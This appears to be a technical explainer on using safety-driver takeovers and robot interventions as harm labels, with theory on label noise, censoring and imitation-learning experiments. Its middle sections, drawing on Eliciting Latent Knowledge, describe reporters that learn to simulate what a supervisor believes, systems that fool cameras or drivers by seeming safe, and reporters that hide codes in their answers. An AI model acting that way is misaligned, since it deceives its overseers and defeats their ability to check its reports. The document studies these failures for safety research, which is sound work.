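# Human Takeovers and Safety-Driver Disengagements as Labels of Impending Harm

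## What takeovers, corrections and disengagements are, and why they are used as danger labels

Developers of automated cars and robots usually have a person supervise the system while it runs. An intervention is any action this person takes that changes what the system does. Most systems log interventions, and developers now use the log entries as training data, assuming that the person stepped in because harm was coming.

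In a typical case, a car under test drives itself down a suburban street. A safety driver, a trained person who supervises the vehicle and must take over when needed, sits behind the wheel. A cyclist pulls out from the kerb. The car holds its speed as though its sensors had missed her, so the driver brakes. Braking switches off the automated mode, and the log records the event with a flag. The cyclist rides on unhurt.

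### What the flag records and what it leaves out

A good log lets an engineer reconstruct much of what happened around that flag. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off, with road video, speed, steering, pedal inputs and the state of the automation. These clips usually show when the takeover happened, who acted, and through which control. But the logged time can be slightly late. In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the logged switch-off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

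Official records contain far less information. The *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), a form from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gives each event one row with the date, the vehicle, who initiated the event, the type of road, and the company's description of the cause. Under rules that begin in 2026, the DMV requires monthly reports on braking events, miles driven and system failures.

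Drivers switch automation off for many reasons, and the flag alone does not show which one applied. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes, stops at red lights and scenes that their reviewers could not make out, which left 6,206 of the 16,446 events. More than six in ten raw flags therefore came from routine driving or from scenes that were unclear. Professional safety drivers also have wide discretion. According to Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), the self-driving company trained its drivers to take the wheel whenever they had any doubt about safety, including doubt about a nearby cyclist's behaviour, but also to make the ride more comfortable or traffic smoother.

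Since late April 2026, Tesla has asked drivers using its "Full Self-Driving" software why they took over. After each takeover, a prompt stays on screen until the driver picks Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or records a voice note. Only Critical plainly means danger. Several drivers admitted to tapping an option at random to clear the screen, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*.

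No prompt can recover the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the driver had not braked. The car might have detected the cyclist and begun slowing down half a second later, or it might have hit her. The intervention prevented anyone from finding out, and this loss is called censoring. An intervention is a false alarm if no harm would have followed without it. A missed danger is a moment when harm was coming and nobody intervened, so it leaves no flag. Waymo's engineers estimated counterfactual outcomes by replaying takeovers in a simulator to predict what the car would have done without the driver, but such estimates are only as good as the simulator.

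### Takeovers, corrections, blocks and disengagements

The braking driver performed a takeover, meaning that the person assumed full control of the robot or vehicle. A correction is a lighter intervention in which the person adjusts or replaces the system's action and then hands control back, as when a technician nudges a robot arm a few centimetres towards a cup and lets go. In robotics the distinction is loose, since many takeovers also end with the person handing control back. A person can also block an action without supplying an alternative, for example by hitting a stop button before a gripper closes. The difference matters for training because a correction contains an example of what to do instead, while a block only marks an action the person did not want.

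A disengagement is the switching off of a vehicle's automated mode, by the driver or by the system itself, though California's reporting rule used a narrower legal definition. Drivers disengage the system based on their own judgement, good or bad, while the system disengages itself based on a self-check. Waymo's cars, for example, handed over control with a sound and a visual signal when the software detected something like a broken wire between the main and back-up driving systems. The driver may have seen nothing wrong. A developer who combines both kinds of disengagement into one set of danger labels is therefore mixing human judgements with diagnostic codes.

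*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how interventions come about and also trains on the long stretches without any, on the reasoning that a person who is watching and leaves an action alone has in effect approved it. This gets more out of a handful of interventions, but it also means that a danger the person misses is labelled safe in the training data.

### Human-gated and robot-gated supervision

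Under human-gated supervision the person decides when to step in. The name comes from a training method for driving policies, a policy being the part of a system that chooses its actions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let a half-trained policy drive until the human expert saw it enter an unsafe situation. The expert then took control, steered back to safety and returned control to the policy, and only these recovery stretches joined the training data. They wrote the gate as a function of the situation $x_t$ at time $t$:

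$$g(x_t) = 1 \text{ if } x_t \notin \mathcal{P}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where 1 means that the human is in control and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of safe situations "as judged by the human expert". So the definition of danger is, quite openly, the expert's opinion. Kelly and colleagues also used that opinion to calibrate a measure of risk. They represented the policy as several neural networks, recorded how strongly the networks disagreed at each takeover, and averaged the last quarter of those values to get a danger threshold.

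Human gating requires someone to watch constantly, which is tiring and impractical when one person supervises a fleet. Under robot-gated supervision, the system requests help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this when either novelty or risk crosses a threshold. Novelty is again the disagreement among several networks. Risk is $1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$, where $\hat{Q}$ is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, discounted so that later success counts for less. The supervisor decides how often the system may request help, and the thresholds are set from that limit.

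A robot gate can also be trained to imitate a human's decisions about when to intervene. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a scoring function to do this. Its target is −1 for the human's action and +1 for the robot's proposed action when that differs from the human's by more than a set tolerance. The robot asks for help when the score is high. This score and the risk score of Hoque and colleagues are both used to judge when help is needed, but neither is trained on crashes. The Hoque score is learned from whether the task reached its goal, and the Cai score from whether a person would have acted differently.

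The two arrangements can also be combined. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) began with a person watching everything. From the second round on, a learned warning system alerted the person, who decided whether to intervene, and those decisions were used to train the next version of the system. This saves human effort, but if the system misses a danger in a later round, nobody sees it and it goes unlabelled.

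### Why developers use interventions as danger labels

A harm label is a training label that marks a moment in a recording when harm was about to happen. Interventions are a useful source of these labels because they mark moments when harm was close but nobody was hurt. Accidents could also supply labels, but failures of working robots can be catastrophic, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a company would have to let many of them happen before it could train a warning to prevent them.

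Takeovers also take little extra work to collect as labels. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) worked with a two-armed robot that assembles sandwiches while an operator stands ready to take over by remote control. The station already logged whether the operator was in control in each video frame, and each unbroken run of frames under operator control is one takeover. It begins when the operator judges that the situation is bad and ends when they have repaired it and hand back control. Because operators react some time after the action that caused the trouble, Sa and colleagues moved the start of each label 1.5 seconds earlier. They left out the stretch from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, where it was unclear whether things had already gone wrong. Such shifting is meant to provide lead time, the interval between a warning and the takeover or harm it warns of.

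A policy that has only imitated expert demonstrations drifts into situations the expert never visited, and human-gated training has the further advantage of collecting data in those situations. The labels also arrive while the system is running, so the next version can train on recent problems. A large fleet can produce many such labels. Tesla's system, for example, has nearly half a million active subscribers, according to Electrek.

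Collecting these labels takes extra work unless somebody has to watch the system anyway. Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden separately, using the number of switches between robot and human control and the time each one takes. The labels also may not indicate danger. In a pilot study with eight people supervising a simulated robot arm, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that participants tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, with little sign that they were reacting to a single bad action. A label from such a log roughly means that the robot was getting nowhere. That may be all anyone wants to know about a sandwich robot, but it is weak evidence that a car is about to hurt someone.

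### Predicting danger or predicting alarm

Many recent warning systems build on a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action. It encodes each situation as a long list of numbers called the latent state. People cannot interpret these numbers, so developers train another component, called a reporter, to extract specific information from them, in this case whether harm is coming if nobody steps in.

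A reporter can be very small. The one in *ContactGuard* (2026), a monitor that tries to predict before a robot's gripper closes whether the grasp will fail, is a single weighted sum:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \hat{z}) = \sigma(w^\top \hat{z} + b).$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the latent state that the world model predicts for a moment just after the gripper closes (rescaled to a common range), $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. *FARM* (2026) also keeps a trained world model frozen, and compresses its internal state to 32 numbers before scoring the risk. Liu and colleagues trained their failure classifier on a frozen latent space too, and labelled the situations just before each human intervention as failures. They state that these labels reflect the human's judgement of risk.

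The question of what such a reporter ends up tracking is a special case of a problem from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any given plan. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake while the camera's picture stayed perfect. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap, and the problem is how to train a reporter to reveal it. The natural method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened.

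Two different reporters pass that training. One translates the predictor's own representation into an answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the direct translator, and the corresponding term for takeovers is a direct reporter. The other answers with what a person would conclude from the same video. This is their human simulator, or human-simulating reporter. Both give identical answers on the training cases, so the training score can't distinguish them. If the people labelling the cases ever make a mistake, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

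Back on the suburban street, suppose the cyclist is in plain view and the car is closing on her. The world model's latent state represents a collision, and any driver would see it coming. Both reporters answer yes. Now suppose that a parked van hides her from the driver's seat while a sensor on the roof has her in view. The latent state represents a collision as before, and a direct reporter answers yes. A human-simulating reporter answers no, because a driver looking at that street would see an empty road. This is the case in which a warning would be worth most. (A direct reporter is no oracle, of course. It is only as good as the world model beneath it.)

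Takeover labels are in one way a worse starting point than the labels in the vault example. There, Christiano and colleagues let people label only the cases where they are confident, using a video that already shows the result of the plan. A safety driver has to judge before there is a result, and taking over prevents that result, so the data contain false alarms and missed dangers from the start. Driving is an easier case in another way, because an ordinary car is not searching for manoeuvres that fool its driver. That changes if developers train the car to minimise takeovers, because a manoeuvre that only looks safe then scores as well as a safe one.

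Changing the training score is not an easy fix either. One suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human-simulating reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among answers that a person would find plausible.

Whether takeover training produces a model that detects danger or one that predicts the supervisor's alarm is partly an empirical question. Theory can show when the labels leave the question open and when they favor one answer. Learning experiments measure whether robots and warnings improve with intervention data, but the results are easy to over-read because both kinds of model would improve as long as supervisors are mostly right. Sa and colleagues say that their own detection test measures agreement with where the operator intervened. Logs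 from public roads add scale and real traffic, but they don't show what would have happened without the takeover. Measuring the gap between danger and alarm requires studying the supervisors themselves, including what they fail to notice. Official records combined with simulation can fill in some of the missing outcomes, subject to the simulator's assumptions. A direct test needs situations in which danger and alarm differ and the true outcome is known. Ordinary logs contain few such situations because good supervision prevents most of them.

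## Theory: what a model trained on takeovers learns to predict

The training method determines what a classifier converges to, so part of the question can be answered without an experiment. Let $x$ be everything the model receives about one moment, for instance ten seconds of video, speed and steering. Let $A$ be 1 if the person intervenes and 0 otherwise. Let $Y_0$ be 1 if harm would follow without an intervention, and 0 otherwise. A danger warning requires $d(x) = P(Y_0=1 \mid x)$, the probability of danger. A takeover log records $A$ instead, so the corresponding quantity is $a(x) = P(A=1 \mid x)$, the probability of alarm.

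### What the training score rewards

Developers usually train such a classifier with log loss, a penalty that grows the less probability the model gave to what happened. If the model outputs $q$ for moments that look like $x$, its average penalty on them is

$$L(q) = -a(x)\log q - (1-a(x))\log(1-q).$$

The slope of this curve is $-a(x)/q + (1-a(x))/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = a(x)$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore moves the output towards $a(x)$, the probability that a person intervenes. The calculation does not involve $Y_0$, so more data of the same kind brings the model closer to $a(x)$, and closer to $d(x)$ only where the two are equal.

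How far they agree depends on the person's errors. Write $m(x)$ for the chance that the person misses a danger at $x$, and $f(x)$ for the chance of a false alarm when $x$ is harmless. Then

$$a(x) = (1-m(x))\,d(x) + f(x)\,(1-d(x)).$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove this for any yes-or-no label that comes out wrong with a probability depending on the case. They also turn it round:

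$$d(x) = \frac{a(x)-f(x)}{1-m(x)-f(x)}.$$

So a developer who knew both error rates at every $x$ could convert alarm into danger, except where $m(x)+f(x)=1$, because there $a(x)$ equals $f(x)$ however great the danger is. Measuring the error rates requires $Y_0$, which cannot be observed once the driver takes over. The cyclist behind the parked van is an example of the exception. The driver brakes about as often when she is there as when she isn't, so a model could not learn about her from any number of takeovers on that street.

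### When alarm and danger rank moments alike

A simple model of the supervisor helps to show when the gap matters. Suppose the person intervenes when

$$\hat p(x)\,C > k,$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability of harm as they perceive it, $C$ is how bad the harm would be, and $k$ is the cost of stepping in, such as effort or a spoiled test run. The person acts once the perceived probability passes $k/C$. If a collision counts as a thousand times worse than an interruption, that threshold is 0.1%. A driver who judged every probability perfectly would then brake at a risk of 0.5%, and 199 of 200 such takeovers would be false alarms. A log full of false alarms can come from excellent supervision.

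Korkmaz and Bıyık use a smoother rule of the same kind in their training algorithm. In their model the chance of an intervention in situation $s$ is

$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_r)] - c\big),$$

where $Q$ is the value of an action, $a_h$ is what the person would do, $a_r$ is what they expect the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. The expectation runs over the person's mental picture of the robot, because they have to decide before they see its action. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, although the chance of hitting it is the same.

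Under some conditions $a(x)$ still puts moments in the right order. Suppose that perceived danger rises with true danger, that $k/C$ is the same everywhere, and that the person's judgement wobbles at random by an amount $\varepsilon$, so that $\hat p(x) = g(d(x)) + \varepsilon$ with $g$ increasing. Then

$$a(x) = P\big(\varepsilon > k/C - g(d(x))\big),$$

which rises with $d(x)$. The model's numbers are not probabilities of harm, but a developer could set a sensible alarm level with a modest set of moments whose outcomes are known. The wobble is useful here. A perfectly steady person would intervene at every moment above the threshold and at none below it, and the labels would contain no order among moments on the same side.

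The two orders separate when something other than danger changes the person's behaviour from one kind of scene to another:

- **Information.** If the person can't see the hazard, $\hat p(x)$ stays low while $d(x)$ is high.
- **Caution.** A driver who is equally wary everywhere only lowers the threshold, which adds false alarms and leaves the order intact. Extra wariness around cyclists lifts their scenes above equally dangerous scenes with lorries. (A developer may want this, if a warning should weigh severity, but the output has then stopped being a probability of harm.)
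- **Inattention.** Someone who watches 90% of the time in all conditions scales every $a(x)$ by 0.9. If their attention fades mainly on long empty roads, the dangers there sink in the ranking.
- **Delay.** A late takeover leaves the start of the trouble labelled safe. Some delay is deliberate. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.
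- **Distaste.** Takeovers for comfort or preference add a term $b(x)$ to the rule, so that they act when $\hat p(x)C + b(x) > k$, and a jerky but harmless lane change can pass the threshold with $\hat p(x)$ near zero.

Some interventions do not improve on the system's action. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored logged human corrections against a reference measure of each action's value, and the human's action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of the corrections.

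Menon and colleagues give a more general condition that preserves the order. The labeller's errors must become more frequent as the true answer becomes less certain, and the difference between the two error rates must also behave regularly. Constant error rates also satisfy the condition. The hidden cyclist case violates it because the person errs most when a collision is nearly certain.

Human errors make it hard to choose an alarm level even if people get dangerous and harmless moments wrong equally often. Menon and colleagues show that if this error rate, $f(x)$, is below one half, the noisy labels preserve whether a moment's risk is above or below 50%. But a collision warning has to sound at risks far below 50%. To catch every moment whose true risk exceeds $t$, the developer needs a cut-off on $a(x)$ of $t + f(x)(1-2t)$. For a true risk of 1%, that is 5.9% in scenes where people err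 5% of the time and 20.6% where they err 20% of the time, so no single cut-off works for both.

### Ten thousand moments

Take 10,000 moments, of which 100 are dangerous. The person intervenes in 80 of the dangerous ones and in 300 harmless ones.

| | Person intervenes | Nobody intervenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 300 | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| Total | 380 | 9,620 | 10,000 |

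A model that predicts every intervention without error would raise 380 warnings, 80 of them for real dangers. Its precision for danger (the share of warnings that are for real dangers) would be 21%, and its recall (the share of dangers it catches) would be 80%. It would miss the other 20 dangers because they are labeled "safe" and it has learned to predict that label.

A developer who tested the model against takeover labels would not discover any of this, because the model would score 100%. A perfect detector of danger would warn at exactly the 100 dangerous moments, and its warnings would match only 80 of the person's 380 interventions. Its measured recall would be 21% and its precision 80%, so the developer would discard it in favour of the model that predicts alarm.

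Adding the accidents to the labels corrects for missed dangers but not for needless takeovers. When harm was coming and nobody stepped in, the harm happened, so a complete log also contains 20 accidents. If the developer marks those moments as dangerous too, a perfect predictor of the new labels raises 400 warnings and catches all 100 dangers. Recall rises to 100%, but precision only to 25%. In general, the model now converges to $d(x) + f(x)(1-d(x))$. This formula no longer includes the misses, but it still includes the false alarms because the log doesn't distinguish the 300 needless takeovers from the 80 necessary ones. The correction also requires the 20 accidents, which supervision is meant to prevent.

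*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines experts' decisions with observed outcomes in a related way, for calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. In simulations, the combined labels performed best except when the experts shared a bias, which is a known failure mode of the method.

### The outcomes that takeovers hide

A developer who trains on harm alone to avoid relying on human judgement faces a censoring problem, because the log contains $Y_0$ only where nobody intervened. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail courts, which never learn whether the defendants they detain would have reoffended, and with banks, which never learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid.

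When a human takes over, no one observes what would have happened otherwise. Training on takeovers assumes that harm was coming, while training on what actually followed treats these cases as harmless. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) examines the problem with the second approach. If doctors reliably treat a group of very sick patients in time, those patients survive, and a score trained on deaths rates their symptoms as low-risk. Doctors who later rely on the score may leave such patients untreated.

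Dyagilev and Saria demonstrated this with an invented disease. Each simulated patient has a temperature and a white blood cell count, one of which tends to worsen through ten levels until the patient dies at the tenth. Patients at levels six to nine may receive a treatment that returns them to a mild state. They trained logistic regression, a standard classifier, to predict death within ten time steps, using 1,000 patients for training and 1,000 for testing. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen one who survives, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

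| Treatment in training | Treatment in testing | Logistic regression | Comparison-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 and 0.974 |
| High temperature, probability 0.1 | Same | 0.978 | 0.990 and 0.991 |
| High temperature, probability 0.3 | None | 0.769 | 0.973 and 0.981 |
| High temperature, probability 0.3 | High cell count, probability 0.3 | 0.510 | 0.978 and 0.996 |

The second row shows the risk of testing a warning under the same supervision that produced its training data. The classifier looks excellent in that test, and its dependence on the treatment pattern appears only when the pattern changes, as it does in a car when the safety driver leaves.

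The scores in the last column come from Dyagilev and Saria's method of training on judgements of which of two states is more severe. These judgements don't depend on who got treated, so they solve the censoring problem. In the simulation they were also correct by construction, since higher readings always meant a sicker patient. A person's judgements, however, would still reflect their blind spots. For example, a driver comparing two streets, one with a hidden cyclist and one without, would call them equally safe.

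Without further assumptions, the log only narrows the share of dangerous moments to a range. In the example of 10,000 moments, the 20 accidents show that at least 0.2% were dangerous. If all 380 takeovers were also necessary, the share would be 4%. The true figure of 1% lies between the two. For a single kind of scene, the range is as wide as the takeover probability $a(x)$, so the uncertainty is greatest where drivers nearly always take over.

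*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded data, whether an outcome is missing must be unrelated to what it would have been, and every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. Both conditions are hard to meet with takeovers. A driver may brake because of a pedestrian's glance that no sensor recorded. And in some scenes drivers always take over, so a model trained on observed outcomes can only extrapolate to those scenes, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out.

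Differences between supervisors can reveal some of the outcomes that takeovers hide. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that when one person's decision hides an outcome, another person's decision might have left it visible. A driver who brakes late reveals outcomes that an early braker hides, provided the two meet comparable traffic. This helps least with the most frightening scenes, where everyone brakes. For those, a developer can ask experts to guess what would have happened without the takeover. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach with neurological patients, using ordinary scores where the outcome is known and expert guesses where treatment decisions hid it. The guesses are useful, but they reintroduce the human judgement that the developer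 was trying to avoid.

### Do the errors average out?

A model trained on takeovers doesn't have to copy the drivers' mistakes, because it can't learn mistakes that follow no pattern.

In the example of the 10,000 moments, the reply is strong if its premise holds. Suppose the person's errors are pure chance, so that they intervene in each dangerous moment with probability 80% and in each harmless one with probability 3%. Suppose too that $x$ contains enough information to tell the two apart. Because no model can predict each intervention, the best it can do is output 80% for dangerous moments and 3% for harmless ones. An alarm that sounds above 50% then catches all 100 dangers, including the 20 the person missed, with no false alarms.

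The same number of errors could instead follow a pattern, with all 300 false alarms involving cyclists riding steadily near the edge of the lane and all 20 misses involving hazards behind parked vans. The best model would then output 100% for the steady cyclists and 0% for the hazards behind vans, so it would again have 21% precision and 80% recall. Error counts alone are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a model will learn.

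Published results follow the same division. Menon and colleagues took images of handwritten sixes and sevens and flipped training labels at random, more often for images that were easy to confuse. Isotron, an algorithm that learns a weighted sum and a rising curve on top of it, still classified 95.7% of clean test images correctly when about 30% of the training labels were wrong, and 80.9% when about 45% were wrong. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a generative model can outperform a single expert it imitates if the expert errs uniformly at random and the model always picks its most probable answer, which works like a majority vote. With several experts, the condition for this kind of improvement is that their errors be uncorrelated (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025).

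These guarantees also need a sufficiently flexible model. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that common training losses can leave a linear classifier little better than chance, even when the label errors are random. A reporter that is a single weighted sum, like the one in *ContactGuard*, is a linear classifier, so its developers can't assume that label noise will average out.

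Part of a supervisor's error is random, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives figures for people who make the same estimate twice. Variation from one occasion to the next accounts for at least 20% of a person's own error when the second guess follows immediately, and at least 49% when it comes three weeks later. The rest is personal bias, which only averaging across people removes, and even that leaves any bias everyone shares. Pooling takeovers from hundreds of drivers would cancel one driver's nervousness about lorries, but it would not correct for hazards hidden behind a van, because all the drivers see the road from the same seat.

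### Why training might favour either reporter

The log-loss derivation assumes a model with unlimited flexibility and data, which no real reporter has. In most of a real reporter's training cases, danger and alarm coincide. How it handles the other cases depends partly on whether it is easier to learn to predict danger or alarm, and Christiano and colleagues give arguments for each.

One argument for the direct reporter is that the world model has already computed what is happening, so translating that result may be the most natural way to answer a question. A direct reporter needs only a description of how the world model represents a coming collision. A human-simulating reporter needs a description of how people reason about entire scenes, and it has to carry out that reasoning itself instead of looking up the world model's conclusion.

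These advantages can shrink as world models grow. The description of human reasoning stays the same size, but a translation may become longer as the model's concepts diverge from ours. If the model tracked a street as low-level physics, finding "a cyclist" in it could take a long formula. The human-simulating reporter may also not need its own description of people. Christiano and colleagues note that a capable predictor must already model human behaviour, and that a reporter could reuse that machinery. Takeover recordings make this easier because they show the driver braking, so a world model that has to predict the next few seconds of a recording has to predict whether the driver will brake. A reporter trained on takeovers can use that prediction and ignore whether the model predicts a collision.

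Systematic labelling errors also make training more likely to produce the human-simulating reporter. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if training an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, the error rate should be well below 1 in 10,000. In the worked example, the labels are wrong 320 times in 10,000.

Proposed ways to clean the data include penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, having an AI critic point out what the person may have overlooked, and rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. Relying on confidence helps little with takeovers, because a driver looking at an apparently empty street is confident. Rechecking the most influential examples won't find 300 false alarms of the same type. The critic is more promising, since it could point to the roof sensor's readings.

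In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument about errors into a theorem. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective under every change in its environment. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

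The harsher result applies to takeover labels because their errors are systematic. But no trained network is optimal under every change of environment, so the theorem describes a limit and does not establish how close a present-day collision warning comes to it. The result for error-free feedback covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internals.

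Friedl and colleagues also show why sharing the sensor data with the supervisor may not be enough. In one of their examples, a person sees every laser measurement that a drone has, but can't interpret the points and so can't tell the shapes of nearby objects.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

The most practical remedy for driving is to take labels from someone who knows more than the observer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the person who sets up a deceptive situation also label it. An engineer who hides a dummy cyclist behind a van knows it is there, so a reporter that copies the driver's view gets the label wrong. Their counterexample is a reporter that simulates an ideal observer who checks every possibility a human could think of. This reporter would match all the staged labels and fail only on dangers that no human understands.

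That failure is fatal for the diamond vault, because the AI system may find tricks based on physics nobody knows. It matters much less on a road, because almost any collision is obvious to a person with the right view. A warning system that simulated such a person would have caught the hidden cyclist. In practice, the main weakness is that engineers can stage only the hazards they think of.

A related idea is to train a model on judgments from several grades of evaluator and extrapolate to a better one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this to language models, which are trained under oversight of varying quality and then asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. For cars, the grades might be a driver's split-second reaction, the same driver's judgment after watching a replay, and the judgment of a reviewer with all the sensor data. The Alignment Research Center considered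 this type of proposal in its 2022 prize contest and objected that a model could learn to simulate each grade separately, and could then behave badly at a grade beyond the training range.

Other remedies leave the labels alone and penalise the reporter for how it computes its answer. One penalises it for reading the later stages of the world model's computation. A direct reporter can answer once the model has worked out the collision, while a human-simulating one also needs the predicted video that the person would see. Christiano and colleagues reply that what a person will believe is sometimes determined before the facts are. Their example is a robber who disables the camera before deciding whether to steal. The parked van has the same effect. It hides any rider from the driver, so the model can predict what the driver will see before working out whether anyone is about to ride out.

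Penalising computation time fared better. The counterexample works only if human-style reasoning takes little computation on the training cases, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset hard enough to give the direct reporter a lasting advantage. They also liked the idea of checking answers across many similar inputs, where a human-simulating reporter might change its answer abruptly as a hazard goes out of view. They argue that a reporter could learn to look consistent, but admit that this argument is far from conclusive.

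The table lists further proposals. The first comes from Christiano and colleagues and the others from the contest.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct reporter | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | A translation fits one predictor, while a simulator needs only the predicted video | The simulator checks for its own predictor and answers nonsense with any other |
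| Require answers to change smoothly | A simulator's answer jumps when a hazard leaves view | The predictor's internal state may itself change abruptly |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system | Direct answers contain usable information about the world | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Compress the internal state first | Compression might discard what is needed to guess a person's beliefs | The best compression may itself simulate the person |
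| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state and rerun it | Edits through a true translation should have sensible effects | The reporter detects the edit and reads it as a coded instruction |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually larger predictors | Each update to an honest reporter should be small | The predictor adopts a new way of predicting, for which simulation is easier to add |
| Train in simulation, where outcomes are known | The labels are true | The reporter may translate honestly in simulation and copy people on real data |

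Each counterexample shows only that a remedy can fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent case that defeats it, because they want methods that will work for systems far more capable than today's. They don't estimate how often such cases arise, and a car maker might accept a penalty that usually works.

Christiano and colleagues designed their penalties to decide between two reporters that fit error-free labels equally well. On a takeover log, the human-simulating reporter fits the labels better than the other one, so a penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh that advantage.

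## Experiments that train robots and driving policies from human interventions

Most experiments with intervention data aim to make a policy better at its task, which requires researchers to decide what a person means by stepping in. Some treat a takeover as a sign that the robot had got into a bad situation, while others treat it as an objection to the robot's last action, or just as a preference for another one. The experiments show whether a policy improves under a given interpretation, but they rarely test whether that interpretation is right.

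### Imitation learning, compounding errors and DAgger

Imitation learning trains a policy on examples of what an expert did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a developer records the situations an expert faced and the actions they took, then trains a network to predict the action from the situation. If a car driven by this network drifts half a metre towards the kerb, where the expert never drove, the data contain no example of how to get back, so the network's next prediction is likely to be worse.

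A rough calculation shows how fast this adds up. Let a run last $T$ steps, let the policy make an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and suppose that it never recovers from one. An error at step $t$ spoils the remaining $T-t$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2.$$

Over a 100-step run, a policy with a 1% error rate that cannot recover from its errors would spoil up to 50 steps on average, compared with one step if it recovered immediately. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in terms of data, saying that the number of demonstrations behavioural cloning needs grows with the square of the run's length.

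DAgger (dataset aggregation) is the standard remedy. The half-trained policy drives, and an expert labels every situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the old data and retrains the policy. After several rounds, the data cover the policy's own mistakes, and the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

DAgger works well when the expert is a computer program, but human experts find it awkward. In one version, a weighted coin toss determines at each step whether the person's command or the policy's takes effect. Kelly and colleagues argue that drivers experience this as lag in the controls and steer worse as a result. DAgger's labels also can't serve as harm labels, because the expert labels calm and dangerous situations alike. The data can indicate danger only if the person chooses when to act.

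### Learning from recoveries and from silence

HG-DAgger lets the person choose when to take over and adds only their recoveries to the policy's training data. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. The policy received seven numbers, such as its speed and the distance to the next car in each lane, while the human expert could see the whole scene. Training began with 10,000 actions recorded from the expert, and each of five later rounds added about 2,000 more.

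Kelly and colleagues also tested their measure of risk, the disagreement among the policy's networks, which they call doubt. If $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' commands for the observation $o_t$, then

$$d(o_t) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2,$$

which combines the disagreement about steering and the disagreement about speed into one number. Kelly and colleagues based the danger threshold on the last quarter of takeovers because these interrupted a policy close to the finished one.

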